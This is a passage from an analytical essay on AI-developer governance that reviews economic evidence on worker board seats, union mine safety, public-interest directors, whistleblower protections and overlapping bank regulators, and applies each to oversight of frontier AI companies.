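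Weiss concludes that these structures are "fragile" and a poor benchmark for public policy. Investors may demand cheaper shares in return for giving up control, and famous startups can bear that cost more easily than ordinary ones. He expects the structures to work best when a company depends less on its investors and suppliers and its stewards are unusually capable. This is a strong argument against trusting formal titles, but it does not support counting principals instead. Weiss advises asking which principal the company could least do without.

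### What the evidence would have to show

The three positions disagree about four questions of fact.

- **Do workers use their power for safety?** If they mostly protect their jobs or the value of their shares, giving them seats or vetoes may only strengthen investors.
- **Do directors who represent the public hold out under pressure?** If they regularly give way to investors and managers, the critics are right that such directors add little. The third position predicts that they will hold out where they can act alone and do not depend on the people they oversee.
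- **Do several regulators tighten control over a company or loosen it?** On the third position, the answer should depend on whether each regulator can act without the others.
- **Have managers at AI developers in fact exploited divisions among their principals?** If they have done so mainly where the principals had to act together, that would favor the third position over the critics' general case against numbers.

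## Do worker representatives make firms safer?

Workers in several European countries have sat on company boards for decades, and economists have studied how this affected wages, jobs and investment. These studies help show whether worker seats make a company harder to run, but few of them cover safety. The best evidence on accidents comes from American coal mines, where miners had power through a union rather than board seats.

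### Board seats and works councils

A large German company has two boards. The executive board runs the business, while the supervisory board hires and fires the executives, sets their pay and approves major decisions such as large investments. Shareholders elect some members of the supervisory board and workers elect the others. Norway, Finland and France have their own versions of worker representation.

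| Country | Number of employees | Workers' seats |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 501 to 2,000 | One third |
| Germany | More than 2,000 | Half, but the chair, who usually represents shareholders, breaks ties |
| Germany (coal, iron and steel) | More than 1,000 | Half, with no casting vote for shareholders |
| Norway | 30 to 50 | At least one, if workers ask |
| Norway | 50 to 200 | At least two and up to one third, if workers ask |
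| Finland | 150 or more | Open to negotiation, with 20 percent of one governing body if talks fail |
| France | 1,000 or more | One, or two on a board of at least 12 |

*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) points out that worker directors are almost always in a minority, so shareholders can outvote them.

German workers can also elect a works council in any workplace with at least five employees. Management must involve the council in decisions about working hours, leave and technology for monitoring staff. If the council objects to a dismissal as unwarranted, the employer has to go to court to override the objection. A works council therefore has more power than a worker director over a few subjects, but none over company strategy or most other decisions that reach the board.

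### Do worker seats paralyze a company?

Michael Jensen, who later argued that a company needs a single measure of success, predicted with William Meckling in 1979 that workers who controlled a company would start "eating it up", turning its assets into pay and benefits for themselves. Investors would expect this and put their money elsewhere. Economists call this the *hold-up* problem.

Testing the prediction is difficult because companies with worker directors differ from other companies in many ways. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) show that a simple comparison can mislead in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* They had records on about 1.6 million Norwegian workers at 128,000 companies from 2004 to 2014. Workers who moved to a company with worker directors went on to earn 4.3 percent more than former colleagues who moved to a company without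 them. Wages were also steadier at companies with worker directors, falling by 0.2 percent when output fell by 10 percent, compared with 0.9 percent at companies without them.

Companies with worker directors pay better and protect wages better because they tend to be large and unionized, not because of the directors. The share of companies with worker directors jumps at 30 employees, where the legal right to them begins, but wages do not jump there. Wages also did not change noticeably in the years after a company first added a worker director. Anyone who compares the safety records of AI developers with different kinds of boards also has to separate the effect of the board from other differences between the companies, and has only a handful of companies to compare instead of 128,000.

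A 1994 change in German law created something closer to an experiment. Until then, nearly all stock corporations, even small ones, had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A last-minute political compromise ended the rule for smaller corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994 but kept it for existing ones, so smaller corporations founded only months apart have been under different board rules ever since.

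*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. As a check, it made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. It found no sign that founders had waited for the new rule, and older corporations could not escape the old one by registering again. The reform also reduced worker representation on boards. Among small listed companies, workers held 29 percent of the seats in the older group and about 3 percent in the younger one.

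There was no sign of hold-up in the companies with worker directors. They had, if anything, more capital per worker than other companies, and they were about as likely to survive. Their output per worker was 2 to 8 percent higher, although that could be due to chance. The estimated effect on pay was small, at 0.4 to 2.3 percent after allowing for differences between workers, and the main comparison ruled out an effect above about 4 percent.

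This is strong evidence that a minority of worker directors does not ruin a company. But most of the companies had fewer than 500 employees, and the study compares giving workers a third of the seats with giving them none. The evidence on giving workers half the seats is weaker and more mixed. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) cites Gorton and Schmid's finding that German companies just above 2,000 employees, the threshold for half the seats, had lower stock market values than those just below it. If the extra seats were that costly, we would expect companies to stop hiring at 1,999 employees, but several studies have found no sign that they do.

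Germany and Scandinavia might be favorable settings for worker representation because their workplaces are cooperative. France is a harder test because its unions and employers have long been hostile to each other. In *A Seat at the Table*, Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025) studied France's 2015 law on worker directors by comparing companies on either side of its 1,000-employee threshold before and after it took effect. At companies that had to add worker directors, fewer workers left or lost their jobs, temporary contracts were less common, and performance did not suffer.

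The 2021 review also studied the economy-wide effects of ten reforms in European countries between 1960 and 2019, some concerning boards and others workplace representatives. Growth, productivity and wages did not change noticeably in the decade after the reforms, and the number of strikes did not fall. These estimates are imprecise, and governments often passed the reforms during crises along with other new laws, so this evidence adds only a little to the company-level results.

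### Why so little changes

Worker directors may do little harm because they have little influence. In surveys that the review summarizes, fewer than 5 percent of Finnish worker representatives thought they could affect strategic decisions. Swedish managing directors described worker directors as completely inactive when boards discussed strategy. Representatives in several countries said management told them about strategic plans after it had decided on them.

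A seat on the board may not give a worker access to the committees where directors do the detailed work. Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025), in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards*, found that employee directors in France had limited access to board committees. At an AI developer, a worker director who was not on the safety committee might see only a one-page summary of the tests, while committee members questioned the people who ran them.

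Worker representatives in Finland got information but very little formal power. A 1991 law let each company negotiate with its workers how they would be represented. The most common choice was a place on the management team, where representatives could speak but almost never vote. One representative told researchers that "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided".

*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared Finnish companies that had 150 to 250 employees before the law with companies that had 50 to 149. Output per worker rose by about 7 percent more at the larger companies, though the true effect could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent. This fits the theory that representatives pass on useful information. The yearly chance that a worker would leave without moving to another job fell by about 2 percentage points. Finland was in a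 deep recession at the time, so representatives may have helped find alternatives to layoffs, which would matter less in good years.

For AI safety, the information effect is the most encouraging of these results. A staff representative could tell the board that the testers had asked for three more weeks, or that a manager had rewritten the summary of their report. But the whole workforce would elect the representative, and most of an AI developer's employees do not test models for danger. Finnish representatives said their most important goals were good working conditions and avoiding layoffs, and preventing layoffs was one of the law's clearest effects.

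None of this evidence tests Ferreras's proposal for a workers' chamber with a veto. A worker director whom shareholders can outvote is one member of a collective principal, so evidence that such directors cause no deadlock does not show that a veto would cause none. The evidence does fit the view that formal powers matter more than the number of parties involved. German works councils, which have more power than most workplace representatives, are associated with fewer dismissals and resignations, while workplace representatives in Finland, who can only receive information and give advice, had no such effect.

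An American AI developer would also lack much of what supports worker representation in Europe, where unions often organize the elections, train the candidates and handle disputes over pay. American labor law restricts some types of joint committees of managers and workers. According to the 2021 review, earlier American experiments with worker participation died out when managers lost interest and no union fought to keep them. A staff safety council that depends only on the chief executive's support could end the same way.

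### Safety in mines and factories

Mining offers a more direct test of whether workers use power to make a workplace safer. At mines under contract with the United Mine Workers of America, the main American coal miners' union, local safety committees inspect the mine themselves and accompany government inspectors. The union's agreement with coal companies also lets the committees close a dangerous section of the mine in extreme cases.

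*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2013) compared union and nonunion underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, using detailed data on their size, geology and mining methods. Union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare, but even the low end is a large difference.

Yet union mines reported more injuries in total. Morantz focused on deaths and traumatic injuries because they are hard to hide, and concluded that union and non-union mines probably report minor injuries differently. Union miners may be more willing to report a strained back. An AI developer whose staff can report problems freely may similarly record more incidents than one whose staff keep quiet. A board or regulator that judged developers by the number of reported incidents could punish the more careful one.

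The study does not show which of the union's activities saved lives. The union staffed the committees, but it also trained miners and pressed the government for stricter rules. Union mines may also have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture, because unions were not randomly assigned to mines. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s mostly found that unions had no safety benefit, or that union mines reported more injuries. Morantz attributes this partly to poor data and partly to bad labor relations, with 414 strikes at bituminous coal mines in 1978 alone.

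Results from other industries are less encouraging. Morantz reviewed research on construction, manufacturing, forest product mills and public employees in the United States, Canada and Britain, and most of it found no significant link between unions and fewer accidents. Joint health and safety committees of managers and workers may reduce injuries when the workers' side is independent of management. Reilly, Paci and Holl, in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), found fewer injuries in British factories where unions chose all the workers' members of the committee than in factories where management handled safety alone. Their data came from a single survey, so well-run factories may just have been more likely to have such committees.

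Finland's law had no visible effect on health. Harju and colleagues looked at long periods of sick leave, which about 8 percent of workers took in a year, and could rule out even a small improvement. Sick leave is a crude measure of safety, but the contrast with the mines is consistent with the idea that workers need some power to act on the dangers they notice.

### When the danger is to other people

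A miner who closes an unsafe tunnel may be saving their own life, but most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm don't work for its developer. The developer's employees would suffer in a general catastrophe too, but no more than anyone else, and they have more to lose if the model is delayed.

If postponing a launch reduced the developer's value by 5 percent, an engineer with $3 million in shares would lose $150,000 and receive only a tiny share of the safety benefit. The miner, by comparison, might lose a few days' pay. Worker power could therefore prevent many deaths in mines but do little to reduce the risks of AI. Worker directors also don't reliably protect outsiders. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests while workers held half the seats on its supervisory board.

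The staff's interests may sometimes conflict with the public's. To stop someone from stealing a powerful model, a developer might want to record what its researchers do on their computers. A body like a German works council would have good reason to resist, because protecting employees from intrusive monitoring is part of its job.

People do not always act in their own financial interest, though, as the protest at Google over Project Maven showed. Many researchers joined AI developers because they were worried about AI. Whether a workers' seat would help depends a good deal on who works at the company when the vote takes place, and that can change quickly because people in the industry often change jobs.

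### What staff can say

Owning shares affects what employees say as well as what they want. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. A public stock listing may reduce this pressure over time, as employees sell their shares and stop depending on the company for permission to sell. But employees who quit would still lose any shares they were waiting to receive.

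In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many dangerous uses of AI were legal. They asked developers to allow criticism, set up an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and protect employees who went public after other channels had failed.

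California has since met part of this request. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least every three months. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the act.

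The California law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A software engineer who happens to see alarming test results may have to rely on weaker, more general laws. The protection also does not cover disclosures to the press, which the letter had wanted protected as a last resort. Covered employees can share information and raise concerns, but they gain no control rights, so directors do not have to act on their warnings.

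Even so, a protected report could matter a great deal if it reaches someone who can act on it, such as an attorney general with the power to investigate. Making such reports may be a more realistic role for employees than outvoting investors.

### Leaving or staying

Some employees have decided they can do more from outside. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI's risks surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

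On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI models, urged safety-minded employees to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Some people with serious worries have stayed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

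The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called leaving an organization "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". Exit can hurt an organization enough to make it improve, but it can also remove the people most likely to complain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose most demanding customers switched to trucks. The railway could count on government money, so losing those customers did not force it to improve, and the ones who stayed complained less. An AI developer with plenty of investors and job applicants may be in a similar position.

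When safety-minded people leave a developer, the effect depends on how much power they had. Suppose 20 of the 50 people on a testing team would refuse to approve a badly tested model, and every release needs approval from three team members chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the three would refuse such a model is 79 percent. If 15 of the 20 quit and only 3 of their replacements share their standards, the chance falls to 41 percent. But if the team can only advise, and management usually ignores it, the 15 give up little influence by leaving and may achieve more by telling regulators what they saw.

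A threat to leave can be more powerful than leaving if many people make it together and the company cannot easily replace them. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023 when they threatened to leave unless Altman returned. One researcher who leaves quietly has much less effect. Where people go also matters. Those who join regulators or outside auditors bring knowledge that they need there. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI and set up another frontier developer, which gave them control over its safety practices but also added a competitor.

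Hirschman's theory predicts that a stronger voice will persuade worried employees to stay, but Harju and colleagues found little support for this in Finland. Moves to another employer, which are mostly voluntary, fell by only 0.7 percentage points after the law, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Few workers may have wanted to change jobs during a recession, and the representatives had little power to fix what bothered them. A hotline or an advisory council at an AI developer might disappoint its staff if it had as little power.

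Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. In a later article on the fall of East Germany, Hirschman described how mass emigration in 1989 alarmed people who had stayed and helped to set off the protests against the government. The resignations of 2026 could have a similar effect if they encourage remaining staff to make demands together. Anthropic announced its training delay about two months after Coxon left, but the timing is weak evidence that the resignation had any influence. It would be stronger evidence if a developer gave its remaining safety staff a new power, such as the right to take an objection directly to the board before a release.

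## Do directors who represent the public improve oversight?

An AI developer's employees know its work well, but many of them own its shares. Directors who represent the public, or a company's stated mission, seldom have much money at stake, but they usually come from outside and tend to know the work less well. Pension funds, a satellite company, two mortgage companies, a carmaker and an ice-cream maker have had such directors. These organizations' histories contain little about safety, but they show whose interests the directors served and whether they could get their way.

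### Officials on pension boards

The best data come from American public pension funds, which invest the retirement savings of teachers, police officers and other public employees. Their boards combine state officials, fund members and outsiders from the general public. Some officials sit *ex officio*, meaning they have a seat because of another job, such as state treasurer. A governor or another politician appoints most of the others.

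In *Political Representation and Governance*, Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018) compared how well these boards chose private equity funds, including venture capital and real estate funds. They studied 13,559 investments that 212 pension funds made between 1990 and 2011. The average private equity fund in the data returned about 10.4 percent a year after fees.

| Who holds an extra 10 percent of the seats | Change in yearly return (percentage points) |
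|---|---|
| Officials whom another official appointed | −0.9 |
| Officials who sit ex officio | −0.5 |
| Fund members whom other members elected | −0.2 to −0.4 |
| Appointed outsiders from the general public | No clear difference |

On a board of ten, replacing one appointed fund member with an appointed official is associated with a yearly return of about 9.5 percent instead of 10.4 percent.

Poor returns probably did not lead states to put politicians on the boards, because most states had fixed the seats by law long before private equity mattered to pension funds. The pattern also held among 47 funds whose boards had kept the same structure since at least 1985. Corporate pension funds, foundations and endowments did no worse in states with many politicians on public boards, so a shortage of capable local people is an unlikely explanation. Caution alone does not explain the poor returns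 either, because funds with many ex officio officials also had larger shortfalls on their worst investments. The worst one in twenty fell at least 21.5 points short of the average for similar investments, compared with at least 15.7 points at funds with no such officials.

Officials might choose badly because they want political support, because they don't understand the investments or because someone is paying them. Andonov and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a 2016 draft of the paper. An extra 10 percent of seats for appointed officials lowered returns by 0.91 points. This effect shrank to 0.62 points after they allowed for the boards' preference for real estate and for funds that invest in other funds. It shrank to 0.37 points after they also allowed for local investments and for small, new funds that few other investors had backed.

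They conclude that politically convenient choices explain roughly half of the shortfall. That may slightly overstate the role of politics. Backing a local property developer can win votes, but choosing an untested manager whom other investors avoided might just be bad judgment.

Inexperience explains none of the shortfall in returns for officials, who had fairly good financial backgrounds, but almost all of it for elected members. In 2014 the board of the Illinois teachers' fund committed up to $20 million to a venture capital fund on a motion by a school band director. On a five-member board, having two people who had worked in asset management instead of one was associated with returns 1.65 percentage points higher.

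Money from the finance industry also seems to lower pension funds' returns. An extra $100,000 in campaign contributions to politicians on the board of a $10 billion fund was associated with a yearly return 0.24 percentage points lower. Most such contributions are legal, but Connecticut's former treasurer, who had an MBA and had been an investment banker, took bribes to direct pension money to certain funds. One of those funds received $27.5 million from the state's pension funds and returned about eight cents on the dollar.

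Joshua Rauh, one of the three economists, said that politicians do better when they appoint someone else to the board, typically an outside professional without conflicts of interest (Kiger, 2019, *How Politicians Hurt Your Public Pension Plan*). The published results support a weaker claim, that appointed outsiders did better than officials but no better than appointed fund members, and perhaps worse than their financial experience would predict.

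These results give AI developers a reason to be careful about which public representatives join their boards. A governor's appointee might care more about a new data center in the state than about another month of testing. Members of a citizens' council might have better motives but be unable to judge a safety report, although training and independent advisers could help. Political motives could have even more influence than they do on pension boards, because pension returns can be measured after some years, while a director who approves a poorly tested model may never have to answer for it.

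### Presidential appointees in the minority

At a company, public directors also have to win votes against directors with other loyalties. The boards below gave them very different chances.

| Company | Seats | Who filled them | Extra votes the public or mission directors needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMSAT (1962 law) | 15 | President 3, telephone and telegraph carriers 6, other shareholders 6 | 5 |
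| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (before 2008) | 18 each | President 5, shareholders 13 | 5 |
| Volkswagen (2015) | 20 | Workers 10, owning families 5, Lower Saxony 2, other investors 3 | 9 |
| Ben & Jerry's (after 2000) | 11 | Self-appointing directors 9, Unilever 2 | 0 |

Congress created COMSAT, the Communications Satellite Corporation, to run the American part of a global satellite system. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) describes COMSAT as a compromise in which Congress rejected government ownership but neither handed the system to the private carriers nor shut them out. Lee Loevinger, who then led the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that the President appoint some of the directors. In an interview for Comsat History, he recalled that the idea helped break a deadlock in the Senate.

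Under the law's section on the *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the President's three directors needed the Senate's approval and served three-year terms. In 1969, *Public Law 91-3* changed the election rules but kept the 15 seats and three presidential appointees.

The President's three directors on COMSAT's fifteen-member board could decide a vote if the carriers' six directors opposed the other shareholders' six. Such disputes were plausible because the carriers were also COMSAT's customers, and the largest of them, AT&T, owned undersea cables that competed with satellites. But if all the shareholders wanted the same thing, their directors could outvote the President's three by twelve to three.

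An AI developer that copied this board would give six seats to cloud companies that own shares, six to other investors, and three to directors who represent the public. Those three could settle a dispute over what the developer should pay for computing power, since the cloud companies would be selling it and the other investors would not. They would probably have less influence over whether to delay a profitable model, the kind of decision they joined the board to influence, because both groups of investors would want the revenue and could outvote them.

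Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had directors appointed by the President, but both companies still misstated their profits by billions of dollars in the early 2000s. Congress had chartered these shareholder-owned companies to support home lending by buying mortgages from banks. On each board, the President's five appointees served one-year terms alongside thirteen directors elected by shareholders.

President George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in July 2008. That September the government took control of both companies, and it eventually put about $190 billion into them. The appointees did not prevent the accounting scandals. The collapse is a poor test of the appointees' oversight, because their seats were empty while the companies bought many of the mortgages that ruined them. But the collapse does show that removing public directors was not enough to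 make the boards careful.

### What Volkswagen's directors agreed on

Volkswagen's board, unlike COMSAT's, had strong representatives of several groups, but the company cheated on American emissions tests from 2007 to 2015. It installed software in at least 11 million vehicles to hide nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 40 times the legal limit.

*The Bug at Volkswagen* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) reports that the Porsche and Piëch families owned 31.5 percent of Volkswagen but had 50.7 percent of the shareholder votes. The state of Lower Saxony owned 12.4 percent and had 20 percent of the votes, enough to block major shareholder decisions. Workers elected half of the 20-member supervisory board, so the worker representatives and the state's two directors together held 12 seats.

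That alliance mattered in 2015, when Ferdinand Piëch, the board's chair, tried to remove the chief executive. The state's premier, the head of the works council and Piëch's cousin all backed the chief executive, and Piëch resigned. The board was capable of a serious fight over who ran the company, but it did not stop a fraud that had been going on for years.

Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015), in *The Bug At Volkswagen*, accept that misconduct was the primary cause of the scandal but argue that the board's composition explains the culture behind it. Piëch wanted to build the world's largest carmaker, and the workers and the state wanted the jobs that growth would provide. None of them had much reason to ask how the company was growing.

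They also argue that worker directors weaken boards indirectly. At German companies with worker directors, the shareholders' directors often deal with management privately, and the full board may receive its papers just before a meeting. A board that works this way is less likely to notice wrongdoing, whoever sits on it. The same could happen at an AI developer if investors moved important discussions out of board meetings after a public director joined.

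Their account is less convincing about the central cause. They blame the directors' conflicting objectives, but also say that those objectives were too similar for healthy distrust. The second explanation fits the facts better because the main groups shared an interest in growth, even though the directors disagreed about the chief executive.

A commentary from ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, blames aggressive expansion, a hierarchical culture and a close-knit group of owners. It finds little connection to the general German practice of considering employees and other stakeholders. Many German companies have had similar boards without a comparable fraud. Fiat Chrysler had no worker directors, but its American subsidiary later pleaded guilty to a conspiracy over diesel emissions.

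On this evidence, Volkswagen's mix of directors did not prevent the fraud but probably did not cause it either. Lower Saxony's directors could have represented people who breathe exhaust fumes, but the state's voters also included many Volkswagen workers. A government that hopes an AI developer will bring jobs or military advantage would have a similar conflict of interest.

### Ben & Jerry's

The conglomerate Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, after the ice-cream maker's share price had fallen by nearly half. Unilever agreed to let nine of the eleven directors choose their own successors. Those nine were responsible for preserving the company's social mission, and because they held a majority, they didn't have to win over the other two.

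According to Fried and Reiter, the agreement let Unilever appoint the chief executive and control finance and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it directed the company's charitable giving. It could also block the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way that a majority of directors reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand.

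For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever backed down. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever, but did not.

A dispute over Israel ended this period. A local licensee had made and sold the ice cream there since the late 1980s. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location, so the licensee could not easily stop selling in the settlements while still selling elsewhere.

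In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted that sentence and told a broadcaster that the announcement did not reflect its position.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him what he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names, which made him the owner of the local business.

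This is Fried and Reiter's first example of "double trouble". Investors suffered boycotts, lawsuits and a fall in Unilever's market value, and the directors' attempt to end the sales made them permanent.

The loss to investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's value fell by almost $10 billion in a very short period around the announcement, but note that the company published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when even more of the change could have had other causes. Unilever's chief executive also announced his retirement in 2022, but by then his large takeover bid had failed and an activist investor had joined the board.

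The directors did get something for their cause by suing over the transfer. Unilever settled, agreeing to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. It later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise benefit them. But Unilever rejected the first groups the board's chair chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had also failed to pay the farmers, which Unilever denied.

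In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Only the owner's two appointees remained. The former directors have challenged the changes in court, so it is unclear whether Magnum had the right to make them.

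Fried and Reiter treat the episode as a warning about guardians who answer to nobody, but it also shows the risk of dividing powers badly. The license was part of both the brand, which the board protected, and the business, which Unilever ran. The board could refuse to renew it, but Unilever could get around the refusal by transferring the business. Similarly, if a safety committee vetoed an AI model's release, management could license the model to another company that released it anyway. To prevent this, the committee would also need power over the model's licensing and sale.

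The case cannot support a general rule about guardians because there are so few firms to compare, and Fried's work as an expert witness in one of the disputes is another reason for caution. An argument over where to sell ice cream is also very different from one over whether a model is dangerous. But the case does weaken the idea that protecting directors from dismissal is enough to make them effective, because Unilever still controlled the staff and the money and used both.

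### Foundations that live on profits

Foundations or trusts have controlled some companies for decades without such a breakdown. A trust that supports a school controls about 80 percent of the votes at Hershey, the chocolate maker. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. The people who run the trust and the foundation largely choose their own successors, as at Ben & Jerry's.

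Fried and Reiter attribute the difference to each body's goals. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, and Hershey's directors have an ordinary duty to its shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is supposed to give the company a stable base, which it can do just by keeping control. It is also supposed to support medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and scientific and humanitarian causes, and it needs dividends to do so. Outside investors want dividends too, so neither the trustees nor the foundation has much reason to fight them.

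Their interests can still diverge. In 2002 Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company, which would have made money for the school and the other shareholders. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, and people in the town of Hershey protested about their jobs. The trustees then abandoned it. Like the officials on pension boards, the attorney general had a political reason to favor local interests over financial returns.

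Other companies avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. Mission-driven bodies control the outdoor clothing company Patagonia and the German engineering company Bosch, for example. A frontier AI developer could hardly do the same, since it needs billions of dollars from people who expect a return.

Hershey and Novo Nordisk therefore give reason to expect stability, but not safety. Guardians who agree with investors will rarely cause a crisis, but will also rarely stop a profitable product. If an AI developer's trustees used its dividends to pay for medical research, each month they delayed a model could leave them less to spend on that research. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, has a mission that may require giving up profit.

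## Do several regulators watch a firm better than one?

Unlike directors and trustees, who have to work inside a company, regulators act from outside. Their powers come from the law, and investors cannot vote them out. Most large companies answer to more than one regulator. The best evidence on whether this improves oversight comes from American banks, which state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting since the 1990s.

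### The same bank under two examiners

Companies often choose who regulates them, which usually makes it hard to tell a strict regulator from a lenient one. If the banks under one regulator fail more often, the regulator may be lax, or weak banks may have sought it out. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying American banks chartered by states. A 1994 law let state and federal examiners take turns inspecting these banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. A fixed schedule determines whose turn it is, so the economists could compare the same bank under state and federal examiners.

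After each inspection the examiners grade the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). The grade affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches. State and federal examiners apply the same rules. Only banks graded 1 or 2 take part in the rotation.

Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners were much tougher on banks than state examiners were. They made 62 percent of the downgrades, and 69 percent of the downgrades to a grade of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. On average, a bank's grade got worse after a federal visit and partly recovered after the next state visit. The gap was widest in the grade for management, which leaves examiners the most room for judgment. AI regulators will face many such judgments, such as whether a developer's safety testers are independent enough of the people who set the launch date.

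Banks also held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits under federal examiners. Their lending grew at the same rate, so the extra strictness did not visibly hurt borrowers, at least in the short run. Some banks seem to have adjusted their books in the six months before a federal inspection. An AI developer could do something similar if it knew when its strictest evaluator was coming.

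Banks were more likely to become "problem banks" later if state examiners had graded them much more leniently than federal examiners had. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between their grades was associated with a 40 percent higher chance. This result is partly circular, because a problem bank is one that examiners have graded 4 or 5. But the states with the most lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and banks there had repaid less of the government aid they received during the financial crisis. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that leniency caused these failures.

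### Why state examiners were softer

The local economy best explains the gap between state and federal examiners. The gap was about 50 percent larger when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher. State officials apparently did not want the state to lose jobs or loans, so they were most lenient when banks were most fragile.

Resources mattered too. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave banks grades closer to the federal government's. Corruption, in which examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, seems not to have mattered. Agarwal and colleagues found that examiners in the softest states moved to jobs in finance less often, and suggest that such moves are a sign of able examiners. Their measure of these moves is rough because it comes from résumés that people posted online.

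CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, objected to the findings in formal comments to the four economists on an early draft. Two of the economists then worked at Federal Reserve banks, and the Federal Reserve was one of the regulators being compared, so they had a conflict of interest. But that conflict does not easily explain why banks failed more often in the lenient states.

### Taking turns and acting together

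Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners both inspected a state bank in every cycle. Afterward they took turns, so each inspected half as often. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar nationally chartered banks, whose oversight had not changed. Once the rotation started, the state banks received better grades, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. They still had the same two regulators, but the stricter one now took part in only every other inspection.

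Suppose a strict examiner has a 60 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in one inspection and a lenient examiner has a 30 percent chance. They inspect once a year and work independently.

| Arrangement | Flaw found within one year | Flaw found within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient examiner alone | 30% | 51% |
| The two take turns | 45% on average | 72% |
| Strict examiner alone | 60% | 84% |
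| Both inspect every year | 72% | 92% |

A second regulator helps when it inspects in addition to the first, and does harm when it is more lenient and half the time inspects in the first one's place. Having both inspect costs twice as much, and the advantage shrinks if each regulator relaxes because the other is there. An AI developer under two regulators would be in the third position's best case if either regulator could act on what it found, but in a much worse one if a certificate from the lenient regulator excused it from the strict one.

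### Banks that choose their regulator

An American bank can pick its regulators by picking its charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Its previous regulators had been looking more closely at how it valued property, and the Federal Reserve had criticized one of its riskier types of mortgage. Both Countrywide and the Office were gone within a few years. Large banks can move more than once. Chase Manhattan switched to a state charter in 1995, and its successor JPMorgan Chase went back to a national one in 2004.

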